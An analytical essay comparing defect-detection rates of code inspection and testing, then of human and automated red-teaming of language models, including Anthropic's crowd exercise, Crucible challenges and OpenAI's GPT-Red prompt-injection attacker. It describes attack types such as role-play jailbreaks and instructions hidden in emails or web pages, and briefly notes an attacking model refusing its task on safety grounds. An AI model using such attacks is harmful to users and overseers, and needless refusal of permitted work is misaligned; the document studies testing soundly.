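NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory made reading part of its development process. To Basili's surprise, this had very little effect on the number of defects. He suspected that developers read carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. In a further experiment, people read more effectively when they knew they could not test afterwards, which supported his suspicion.

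The laboratory then tried Cleanroom development, in which programmers do not run their own code and leave testing to others. In its first Cleanroom project, of about 40,000 lines, developers spent about half of their coding time reading, instead of the usual tenth, and the failure rate in testing fell by 25%. Two developers read all the code, but only 26% of the faults were found by both. Basili took this as a sign that they were still not applying the technique as well as they should.

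## Repeat experiments and pooled figures for code

Researchers have repeated Basili and Selby's comparison of reading and testing many times, mostly with students, and the better method varies between experiments. The pooled published figures are also inconclusive, because inspection does better on the mean and testing does better on the median.

### Three experiments, three results

In *Detection or isolation of defects?* (Runeson and Andrews, 2003), 30 students on a software testing course at Washington State University looked for faults in two short C programs. One counted lines of code, and the other calculated the correlation between two sets of numbers. Each had about 200 lines and nine faults, all made accidentally by the original programmer. Every student inspected one program and tested the other. They followed usage scenarios through the code when inspecting, and wrote tests to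 run every branch when testing. With both methods, they also tried to locate the fault behind each failure.

The same researchers repeated the experiment in 2005 with 14 students on the same course. In 2008, a different team ran a modified version with 22 student interns at Åbo Akademi University in Finland. The team planted nine faults in each of the programs, which were about 250 lines long and handled spacecraft data and smart cards. Inspectors and testers both checked the programs against detailed requirements, and the inspectors had no scenarios or checklists. Runeson and colleagues compared the three sets of results in their 2014 analysis.

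| Experiment | Method | Defects found, of 9 | Minutes spent | Found per hour | Located per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State, 2003 | Inspection | 2.43 | 105 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| | Testing | 3.27 | 115 | 1.74 | 1.38 |
| Washington State, 2005 | Inspection | 2.93 | 93 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| | Testing | 3.00 | 152 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Åbo Akademi, 2008 | Inspection | 2.46 | 115 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
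| | Testing | 0.82 | 117 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

In 2003, testers found significantly more defects, but they also worked longer, and the difference in defects found per hour was not statistically significant. In 2005, testers and inspectors found almost the same number of defects, but testers took an hour longer, so inspectors found significantly more per hour. In Finland, inspectors found three times as many defects as testers in the same time.

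The 2005 experiment was supposed to be an exact repeat, and the only difference Runeson and colleagues could identify was how long people worked. The students had signed up for two hours, but nobody made them stop then. If the 2005 testers had found their three defects in the 115 minutes that testers took in 2003, their rate would have been about 1.6 per hour instead of 1.2. A detection rate therefore depends partly on when people stop. Someone who tests for another hour after finding their last defect lowers the measured rate, even though the method is no worse. The same would apply to a person attacking an AI model.

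The Finnish result is much harder to explain because the programs, the faults, the versions of both methods and the researchers all changed at once. The Finnish team also enforced the two-hour limit. Runeson and colleagues calculate that separating the effects of four such factors would take 16 experiments. One possible cause is that the Finnish team piloted the inspection task on two people but did not pilot the testing task. At least half of the testers located no faults, which suggests that something about the task hindered them.

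Across all 66 students, inspectors averaged about 1.5 defects per hour and testers about 1.2. Without the Finnish experiment, both averages are about 1.6. Inspection's overall lead therefore comes almost entirely from the Finnish experiment, where testing went unusually badly.

The three experiments also don't consistently show that inspectors are better at locating faults. In the 2003 experiment, testers found defects at a 19% higher rate than inspectors but located them at only a 4% higher rate. In the other two, however, testers and inspectors located about the same share of the defects they had found. These testers had the source code, and the programs were tiny, so tracing a failure was probably much easier than it would be in a large system.

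Such disagreement is common in software research. Runeson and colleagues cite a survey of 133 replications in which researchers repeating their own experiments confirmed the original result more than 80% of the time, while other teams fully confirmed it only 26% of the time.

### Repeats of the Maryland and NASA experiment

The Maryland and NASA experiment stopped timing before anyone traced a failure to its fault. A 1995 replication at the University of Kaiserslautern, which Lott and Rombach describe in detail, added that step. Two groups of students, one of 27 and a later one of 23, used code reading, functional testing and structural testing on three C programs of 260 to 282 lines. They reported failures, or inconsistencies when reading code, and then had to find the faults responsible.

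In the second group, the three methods did not differ significantly in the share of failures students observed. Readers took a long time to notice failures but then needed very little extra time to locate the faults. Functional testers noticed failures fastest and needed much more time to locate the faults, but they still had the highest rates of both failures observed and faults located.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997) compared nearly the same three methods in an experiment with 47 students. The methods were about equally effective overall, but the best one depended on the program and its faults. Combining methods was consistently much more effective than using any one alone.

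The results for code reading look considerably worse in the largest set of replications. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, ran the experiment eight times with 455 students at four universities in Spain and Uruguay. Mean effectiveness was 79% for equivalence partitioning (a form of functional testing), 78% for branch testing and 47% for code reading. Six of the eight replications included code reading. The study did not compare detection rates.

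However, the scoring favoured testing. A reader got credit only for reporting a fault, while a tester got credit for writing a test that would expose it, even if the tester didn't notice the wrong output. At the Uruguayan university, which left out code reading, students never ran their tests. Basili and Selby's testers noticed only about 70% of the failures their tests exposed. If the same were true here, the two testing methods would be about 55% effective, and their lead over reading would fall from more than 30 percentage points to about eight. The 70% figure comes from a different experiment, so this correction is rough, but the gap is probably much smaller than in the published averages.

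Reading was much less effective than testing on two of the three programs, but only slightly less effective on the third, which handled a tree of data. Juristo and colleagues could not explain the difference, since one of the other two programs was of a very similar kind to the tree program. They suspected that the faults planted in the tree program were easier to find by reading.

### Averages that disagree

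*A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) uses 68 papers to estimate typical figures for each method. The table gives detection rates in defects per staff-hour.

| Method | Lowest rate | Mean rate | Median rate | Highest rate | Mean effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and reviews | 0.16 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 6 | 34% |
| Tests of all kinds | 0.04 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 2.47 | 50% |

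The survey can be cited accurately in favor of either method, because inspection is 48% faster than testing by the mean, while testing is 27% faster by the median. A few very fast inspections raise the mean for inspection well above its median, and some very slow tests lower the mean for testing below its median.

The median is probably a better guide to an ordinary project, because one exceptional result affects it less. But neither average comes from a fair comparison of methods on the same material. Wagner gave every result equal weight, whether it came from a single experiment or was already an average, because he often didn't know the sample sizes. He also used "inspection" for all kinds of document reading, so his inspection rates cover more than code.

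The results for effectiveness are less ambiguous, with tests finding a larger share of the defects by both averages. The medians were 47% for testing and 30% for inspection. But the ranges were very wide, from about 8% to 93% for inspection and from 7% to 89% for testing, so effectiveness evidently depends a great deal on how well people carry out a method and on what material.

### The cost of finding and repairing a defect

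Wagner's survey also covers repair. Its median for removing a defect is 1.95 staff-hours after a code inspection, 2.5 after a unit test, 4.55 after an integration test and 6.2 after a system test, which runs the whole program. Adding these to the time it takes to find a defect gives a rough total cost:

hours per repaired defect = 1 / detection rate + hours to remove the defect

| Method | Hours to find (median) | Hours to remove (median) | Total from medians | Total from means |
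|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | 0.85 | 1.95 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Unit test | 0.67 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Integration test | 0.67 | 4.55 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| System test | 0.67 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

Code inspection now takes the least time per defect by either average, with finding and removal combined. By the medians, it takes longer than testing to find a defect, so its whole advantage comes from faster removal. Compared with unit testing, inspection takes about 0.2 hours longer to find a defect and about 0.55 hours less to remove it.

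Wagner attributes the difference to the extra work of locating the fault after a test. This probably accounts for most of the difference between inspection and unit testing. It cannot be the only reason system tests take so much more effort, since a fault that survives until then may be harder to fix and affect more of the program.

The calculation is rough because it uses one detection rate for every kind of test and one for every kind of document inspection. The rates and the removal times also come from different sets of studies, some of which may have double-counted or omitted the time to locate a fault.

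It also leaves out setup time. Wagner cites typical setup times of half an hour per function point for unit tests and one hour for system tests. A function point is a unit of software size, based on what a program does for its users. At Hewlett-Packard, planning and starting an inspection took 2.5 hours. Suppose each method finds ten defects in a program of 20 function points. Including setup, the time per defect rises to about 3.0 hours for one code inspection, 4.2 for unit tests and 8.9 for system tests. Inspection's lead grows, but it would shrink if the program needed several inspections.

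A method that takes fewer hours per defect can still take more hours overall, because it may leave more defects behind. In Wagner's figures, repairing a defect after release typically takes about 27 hours. Suppose a program has 100 defects, of which code inspection would find 30 and unit testing 47. If users eventually report every remaining defect, the total work is about 1,970 hours with inspection and 1,580 with testing. If users report only a tenth of them, it's about 270 hours with inspection and 290 with testing. The totals are equal when users report about one remaining defect in seven. These effectiveness figures are averages for inspections and tests in general, so the example shows only that which method takes less time overall can depend on how many remaining defects users report.

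### Inspect designs, test code

In a 2006 review of ten experiments and two case studies, Runeson and colleagues advised inspecting requirements and designs but testing code. They also suggested that inspection and testing might complement each other, since they tend to find different defects.

The advice about code fits the later evidence fairly well. Neither method is reliably faster at finding defects in code, and testing usually finds at least as many as reading does. The Finnish experiment is the clearest exception. There is still a good case for reading code that is hard to test or whose failures would be hard to trace.

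The experiments by Runeson and Andrews, Roper and colleagues, and Juristo and colleagues support combining methods more strongly than choosing one, but none shows how to divide a fixed number of hours between them. Two methods together normally find more failures than one alone, partly because people have spent more time looking.

### Code review since the formal inspection

Few companies still hold the meetings that Fagan described. In modern code review, a programmer submits a proposed change through an online tool. One or more colleagues read it when they have time and comment before it becomes part of the program.

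Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, three Microsoft engineers, reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. At least half of the comments were about how easy the code would be to maintain. Developers spent an average of six hours a week on reviews, and the median wait for all required approvals was about 24 hours.

The 15% figure does not support the title, because the share of comments about defects does not measure the detection rate, as the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out. If 15% of comments are about real defects, a reviewer who writes 20 comments an hour finds three defects an hour, close to the rate of the professional readers in the Maryland and NASA experiment. At two comments an hour, the same share yields fewer than one defect every three hours. The share was similar in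 the formal inspections at Lucent, where 18% of recorded issues were true defects, so the 15% figure is not evidence that modern review is much worse than formal inspection.

Review comments are much more useful when the reviewer knows the code. According to Czerwonka and colleagues, programmers considered 33% of comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program, and about 67% by the reviewer's third time there. Comments were less useful when a review covered 20 or more files. An experiment that gives people unfamiliar code may therefore underestimate what a regular reviewer can do, although its small programs make the task easier.

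Reviews also have purposes other than finding defects. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, by Bacchelli and Bird (2013), found that Microsoft developers and managers mainly wanted reviews to find defects. In practice, the reviews were less about defects than people expected, and they also spread knowledge and produced alternative solutions. The six hours a week cover all of these purposes, so counting all of that time as defect detection understates how many defects review finds per hour.

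*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found only one study that compared modern review directly with testing, the 2003 experiment at Washington State. That experiment had students write tests for a single session and did not examine a company's test suite that runs after every change.

### What automation changes

Running a test used to take much more work. Lott and Rombach report that in Hetzel's 1976 experiment, staff submitted each job to the computer and fetched the output, which took an average of 15 minutes. Today a test suite can start automatically whenever a programmer submits a change.

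Wagner's figures allow a rough estimate of the time automation might save. Unit tests take half an hour per function point to set up and about a quarter of an hour to run. A program of 20 function points would therefore need ten hours of setup and five hours of testing for each version, or 60 hours for ten versions tested by hand. If automation doubled the setup time but each run then took no tester time, the total would be 20 hours. In practice, maintaining the tests and examining the failures would reduce that saving. Still, the old detection rates for testing include a lot of work that a modern team would do only once.

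Static analysis tools automate part of code review by searching code for suspicious patterns without running it. In an earlier study of three such tools for Java, Wagner and his colleagues found that the tools detected 81% of the known defects but only 22% of the most severe ones. On average, 66% of the warnings were false alarms, which people had to identify by reading the code.

Language models can write more detailed reviews, but people may spend just as long checking them. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 participants, nearly all working developers, carry out 72 reviews of small programs containing 48 planted issues. Participants started some reviews from scratch, some from comments by GPT-4, and some from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

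Reviewers who started with GPT-4's comments kept 89% of the issues it had raised. They found more minor issues than people working alone but did not find more of the severe ones, and they saved no time. They also concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed out and searched less elsewhere. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one would not necessarily save time. Even reviewers given the complete list of planted issues saved none, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

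Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI agents can now review routine changes more cheaply than people, and that people should approve only high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which someone must be legally accountable. His paper synthesises existing studies and does not measure defects per hour for agents and people on the same code. If nobody checks an agent's findings, review takes almost no human time, so the agent's detection rate per human hour is very high even if it misses most defects. For that arrangement, it would be more useful to compare the share of serious defects each method finds and the number of false alarms it raises.

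## Human testers of language models, with and without a structure

People who test language models often have much less guidance than code inspectors, who have a checklist, a set role and a fixed order of work. In the studies that timed language model testers, a list of things to test or a stream of suggested tests made them considerably faster, but most of those studies are small and old.

### Anthropic's crowd

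*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and very loosely structured exercise. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its models, and they made 38,961 attempts. Each attempt was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which the worker tried to make an AI assistant say something offensive or harmful. Workers received a short list of example topics and a few rules, such as keeping to one topic per conversation and writing down their plan first, but no definition of "harmful". At each turn they saw two answers and chose the worse one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

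Workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, or roughly 13,600 in all. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations and could complete at least ten an hour, so they produced at least 3.5 successes per hour. The crowd work cost at least $60,000, or about $4.40 per success. Engineering, training and running the models raised the total cost at least tenfold.

These figures count successes and not distinct failures, so they make the crowd look much more productive than it was. Some workers asked again and again for an insulting term for some group that starts with some letter, changing only the group and the letter. Since they earned the same for every five conversations, they had a good reason to do this. If one success in five exposed a new weakness, the rate would be 0.7 per hour and the crowd's pay would come to $22 per weakness. The true share is unknown. (Other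 people who read the transcripts also often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.)

The crowd missed whole types of attack. The models had learned partly from Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempt to make them write a malicious program. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that a model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, a type of attack they did not find in the crowd's data. About 50 workers made 80% of the attempts, so the variety of attacks depended heavily on their ideas. Ganguli and colleagues had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity and were unsure how much more guidance they should have given.

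### A list of abilities to test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a procedure from software testing and called it CheckList. Testers fill in a table. Each row is an ability that a language model should have, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events. The three columns are types of test:

- simple questions with known answers
- changes that should make no difference, such as replacing one city with another in a customer's complaint
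- changes that should push the result in a known direction: adding "You are lame" to a complaint, for instance, should not make a model rate it as more positive

To find out whether this helped, the researchers gave 18 people with experience of language software two hours to test a model, including the time to read the instructions. The model decided whether two questions meant the same thing. For example, it should have recognised that "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are different questions. Six people received no further guidance, six received short descriptions of the abilities, and six received both the descriptions and templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills with many different words. All 18 used only the first type of test.

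| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Example inputs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Bugs worth fixing, per hour | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

A "bug worth fixing" is a test whose failures the tester rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity. A test counts once even if it contains hundreds of inputs, so these figures come closer to counting distinct failures than the crowd's figures do. A person who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again, and the overall results were nearly identical.

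Most of the improvement came from the list, which multiplied the number of bugs found by 2.5. The templates added only another 13%. People without the list tested a few familiar abilities, while those with it covered the full range. Each group had six people, so one very good tester could noticeably change its average, and skill varies a lot between testers, as it did in Anthropic's crowd. Still, the difference between having no guidance and having the list is large compared with the spread within the groups.

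The templates may be worth more than the 13% gain in the long run, because a team could reuse the test inputs on later versions of the model. In two hours, a person using the templates produced about 2,700 inputs, compared with about 42 for a person with no guidance. The experiment used a single version, so it could not measure the benefit of reuse.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial model that classified text as positive or negative. The team already had its own tests, including some for negation. It thought of about 30 new tests, had time to build about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. There is no count of these bugs, and the researchers helped to write the tests, so the session doesn't give a detection rate.

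### A model that proposes the tests

CheckList provides a structure for deciding what to test, but people still have to think of the examples. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model, GPT-3, to write them. The tester starts with a few example tests on one topic. GPT-3 then writes a batch of similar tests, typically 25 to 150, and AdaTest runs them on the model under test and ranks them by how likely they are to be failures. The tester reads the top few and accepts those that are valid and on topic. GPT-3 uses the accepted tests as examples for its next batch, so the suggestions move towards inputs that the model under test gets wrong.

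Ten people with a background in machine learning compared AdaTest with CheckList. They tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early text generator, in eight sessions of eight minutes each. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates, which the researchers removed. Someone found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, and the difference was one test.

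Part of the gain comes from failures that depend on small differences in wording. The sentiment classifier rated "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. Few people would think to try both. In an earlier set of CheckList tests on the same topics, the classifier failed on at most 4% of inputs, yet people using AdaTest found many failures on those topics.

In a second experiment, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation model would label as toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes writing their own statements, with the model's label updating as they typed, and then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. But they always used AdaTest second, after they had learned something about the model. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that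 practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which still leaves a fourfold gain.

The second experiment also provides some evidence about expertise. Half of the testers were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. Six other people then judged whether they might post the statements themselves. Statements that testers wrote for their own side passed twice as often as those they wrote for the other side. Someone who knows a group from the inside may therefore find twice as many valid failures in the same time, even if the raw counts are equal.

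*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, an extended version of the tool with ready-made requests that testers could edit and send to the suggesting model. Six industry practitioners used it for 30 minutes each and found about 0.8 failures per minute. The study had no comparison group, but the paper cites earlier work in which testers found 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest.

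A detection rate for a language model means little unless one knows what counts as one failure. At 0.2 to 0.5 per minute, CheckList's users would find 12 to 30 failures an hour, but in the experiment with 18 people they found about three. The main reason is probably that the two rates count different things. The higher rate appears to count single inputs that the model got wrong, while the lower one counts whole tests that exposed a bug worth fixing. Similarly, the six users of AdaTest++ found nearly 50 failures an hour but sorted their tests into only about nine new topics an hour.

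The models in all of these experiments are long outdated. A current model would not fail on "I really like this place", so the hourly rates are almost useless for estimating how many failures a tester would find today. The comparisons between conditions are more likely to hold, because they depend on how people search. Without help, people think of few kinds of test and write examples slowly. The size of the gain on a current model is much less certain.

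### Guidance and tools in studies from 2026

The most direct recent comparison is *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), in which 71 people attacked a shopping assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5, both with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested messages to send, each with a strategy and a reason. A typical suggestion was for the tester to say that their mother could not afford her medication and ask which supplements she could take instead. A second agent flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report.

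With this help, the average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The number of successes per hour may have risen by more or less than that. Even if reading the suggestions had halved the number of attacks people could make in an hour, their successes per hour would still have risen to about 1.8 times the earlier number. People also tried a wider range of attacks, although the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

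The testers often accepted the second agent's verdicts and the third agent's drafts with little change, much as code reviewers kept most of GPT-4's comments. This presumably saves time, but it leaves the decision about what counts as a failure largely to a model.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports how long testers worked but has no unguided group. In the study, 20 people from South Korea tried to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini repeat stereotypes about graduates of universities outside Seoul. Eighteen of them said these stereotypes had caused them at least some discomfort. They had 20 minutes of training, optional prompt templates and 45 minutes for the task. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, which is about 3.5 successes per person-hour, or 2.4 if the training is included. Most people's early attempts failed,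 and they improved markedly after their first success. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short, so the rate for practised testers could well be higher.

The testers' distress also rose sharply during the session, which the number of failures found per hour doesn't reflect. Five people reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who could choose their own topics, mostly said they enjoyed the task.

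The wording of the instructions may also matter. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then took instructions from five exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's, rewrote them in 45 versions and gave them to an attacking model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%.

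This is weak evidence about people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may make a model refuse the task on safety grounds, which would not happen with a human tester. No set of instructions was tried both with and without examples, so other differences between the five sets could also explain the result. Their finding about subject matter is probably more useful. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success nearly as much as changing the model under attack. A team that finds few failures may therefore have a good model, or it may have had its testers look for the wrong kinds of harm.

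People can also hold back for reasons that would not affect a program. In think-aloud sessions with 11 human red-teamers, *PersonaTeaming* (2026) found that the red-teamers were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote in the first person as an invented user.

*Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, used seven specialists for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000, or roughly $139 an hour. Anthropic's crowdworkers earned $15 to $19 an hour when they completed ten conversations an hour. A specialist would have to find seven to nine times as many distinct failures per hour to match the crowd's cost per failure. This comparison doesn't apply to attacks that the crowd would never think of.

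### How OpenAI organises outside testers

OpenAI has used outside experts to test its major models since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues write that staff first decide which risks matter most for the new model, then choose testers suited to those risks. Staff gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, but were more concerned with misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3.

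Staff then choose which version of the model to share with testers. An early version shows what the model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards, but some of its failures will be gone by release. A nearly finished version is closer to what users will get but leaves less time for fixes. Testers may use the ordinary product, a programming interface that lets them send many prompts automatically, or a platform that shows several answers side by side.

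OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks. If it already has a particular threat in mind, it may specify the subjects to test and how to present the findings. Testers usually record each prompt and answer, the type of problem, a risk level and their reasons for it. Staff then decide whether each finding shows a breach of existing policy, calls for a new policy or reflects a difference of opinion about what the model should do. Testers of GPT-4o, for example, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built a safeguard and an automated evaluation in response.

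Organisations use the term "red-teaming" differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at firms that red-team for others described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while people at technology companies put more emphasis on interpreting a model's responses and on human factors. Teams from the two groups could spend the same number of hours on the same model and count different things as failures.

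Neither Ahmad and colleagues nor Ganguli and colleagues report failures per hour, although Anthropic's figures for pay and pace allow the rough estimate above. OpenAI's testers already record most of the information needed to count failures. To calculate failures per hour, OpenAI would also have to log the testers' hours and the time its own staff spend checking the findings, and merge reports of the same weakness.

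## People and programs attacking the same AI models

When people and programs attack the same AI models, the programs usually succeed more often. Researchers rarely record how long people spent on their attacks or how long it took to build the programs, so these results don't show that programs find more failures per hour of human work. The largest set of records comes from Crucible, a website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. The largest gap between people and programs was found with GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models.

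### The Crucible challenges

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a set of puzzles. In a typical puzzle, an AI system has a secret that the user must obtain. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program that sends them automatically, and Dreadnode supplies sample code.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Their success rate is the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user solved the challenge, however many attempts it took.

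| Approach | Pairs of user and challenge | Share solved | Attempts per pair | Attempts per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6% | 8 | 17 |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% | 472.5 | 680 |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% | – | – |
| Automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% | – | – |

The table treats Mulla and colleagues' averages of 472.5 and 8 attempts as per pair, although the paper describes them as per session. Per session cannot be right, because the 868 automated sessions they identified would then come to about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total for the whole site. Averages per pair give almost exactly the recorded total.

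Users with programs solved more of the challenges they tried, but they needed about 40 times as many attempts per solved challenge. An extra attempt takes some work by hand but almost none with a program, so neither the success rate nor the number of attempts shows which approach is faster.

### Who automated their attacks

Users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. Many others barely tried, and someone who typed three messages and left counts as a manual failure. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved anything, while one user made 37,698 attempts.

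The challenges might also have differed in difficulty, since people have little reason to write a program for something they can solve by hand in five minutes. However, the published rates for each challenge suggest that this made little difference. If the users with programs had solved each challenge only as often as manual users did, they would have solved about 48% of them, almost the same as the manual average. So the choice of challenges does not explain automation's lead of 22 percentage points, but differences between the people still could.

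Mulla and colleagues inferred from the logs, without asking the users, which sessions were automated. They first labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. A statistical classifier and two language models then helped sort the rest. The two language models often disagreed, with Claude 3.7 identifying 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identifying 881. The researchers think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. The ten-request rule also put the people who gave up soonest into the manual group, which lowers that group's success rate.

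Pairs that mixed both approaches did worse than pairs that used only automation. Many people probably tried by hand first and wrote a program only after failing, so the mixed group would contain more of the hard cases. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that manual work made the programs less effective.

### What the solving times measure

When manual users succeeded, their median solving time was 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. By these medians, manual users were 7.7 times faster, although Mulla and colleagues put the figure at 5.2. They suggest that selection explains some of the difference, because the challenges people solve by hand are the easiest ones.

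These are calendar times from a user's first submission to the successful one, including nights and weekends in between. On the challenge whatistheflag4, manual users took 3.9 minutes and automated users 25.8 minutes, apparently by the median. By the mean, manual users took 321 hours and automated users 0.6 hours. Manual users were almost seven times faster or more than 500 times slower, depending on which average is used. Most of them probably solved it within minutes, while a few probably came back to it weeks later.

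Calendar time is no better as a measure of the work behind a program. If a user spends two hours writing a program that then solves the challenge in 12 minutes, the log shows only the 12 minutes. If another user spends half an hour on a program, starts it in the evening and finds the answer ten hours later, the log shows ten hours.

Even with accurate hours, the result would not be a detection rate, because the designers built all 30 challenges to be solvable. Users solved them 3,233 times in total, but obtaining a secret that someone else has already obtained does not count as finding a new failure.

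*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) had language models attempt 70 Crucible challenges without human help, usually ten times each. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. The paper reports that models were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on hard challenges, but the same problem with time probably affects this claim. If the human times came from the same logs, much of that difference comes from time when nobody was working. Manual users who solved brig1, the hardest challenge in the earlier data, took an average of 1,493 hours, or 62 days, which must include long breaks.

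### GPT-Red and the human competitors

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it play against other models. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever its attack made a defending model fail, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. It can try an attack on its target, see the response and revise the attack before submitting a final version.

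OpenAI announced its GPT-Red model in July 2026. The announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded on 13%. The scenarios tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

The human attacks came from a public competition in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. The competitors made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). The organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the second of the two main waves, so it received fewer attempts than the other models.

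The 13% is more likely to show how often a typical human attack worked than the share of scenarios in which at least one competitor succeeded. That share must have been at least 35% for GPT-5.1, because it was 35% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that resisted best in the competition. For the technical paper, *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written attacks from the competition's data, had models write replacements and compared average success rates. Some of the human attacks may have been written for other models.

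Part of GPT-Red's lead over the human competitors came from practice against the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the competitors when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could try its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. The competitors could also try attacks before submitting them, but their skill and effort varied widely.

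Wallace and colleagues note that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. The competition could not test this because its organisers chose each scenario, the harmful action to aim for and where the attack would go. GPT-Red has also had less training in attacks that use images or take several turns of conversation.

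### Why 84% and 13% give no hourly rate

OpenAI did not publish the number of distinct failures or the human hours for either side of this comparison. The announcement also doesn't give the number of attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues counted attempts in the competition but did not report how many hours people worked. The 464 competitors achieved 3.7 successes per hour across all 13 models if they worked an average of five hours each, or 0.37 if they averaged 50 hours.

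The number of successes can also exceed the number of distinct failures. One competitor succeeded 63 times with nearly identical attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models. These could count as 63 failures, as 21 (one for each scenario), or as one weakness that several models share. The organisers removed exact duplicates only when they targeted the same model in the same scenario.

The number of hours people spent building GPT-Red is missing. The technical paper has 18 authors, and OpenAI had been training earlier versions for six months. If all 18 spent half their working time on the project during those months, that would be about 9,400 hours. To match a person who finds one distinct failure per hour, GPT-Red would have to find 9,400, and more if the time spent checking its results is counted. It might well do that, since it can run day and night, but its 84% success rate doesn't show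 whether it has.

Counting only the failures in this test would be just as misleading, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train and evaluate each new model, and the time spent building it should be spread over all of them. If OpenAI's copy of the competition had all 41 scenarios, 84% is about 34 of them. Counting only those 34 failures over 9,400 hours gives one every 276 hours.

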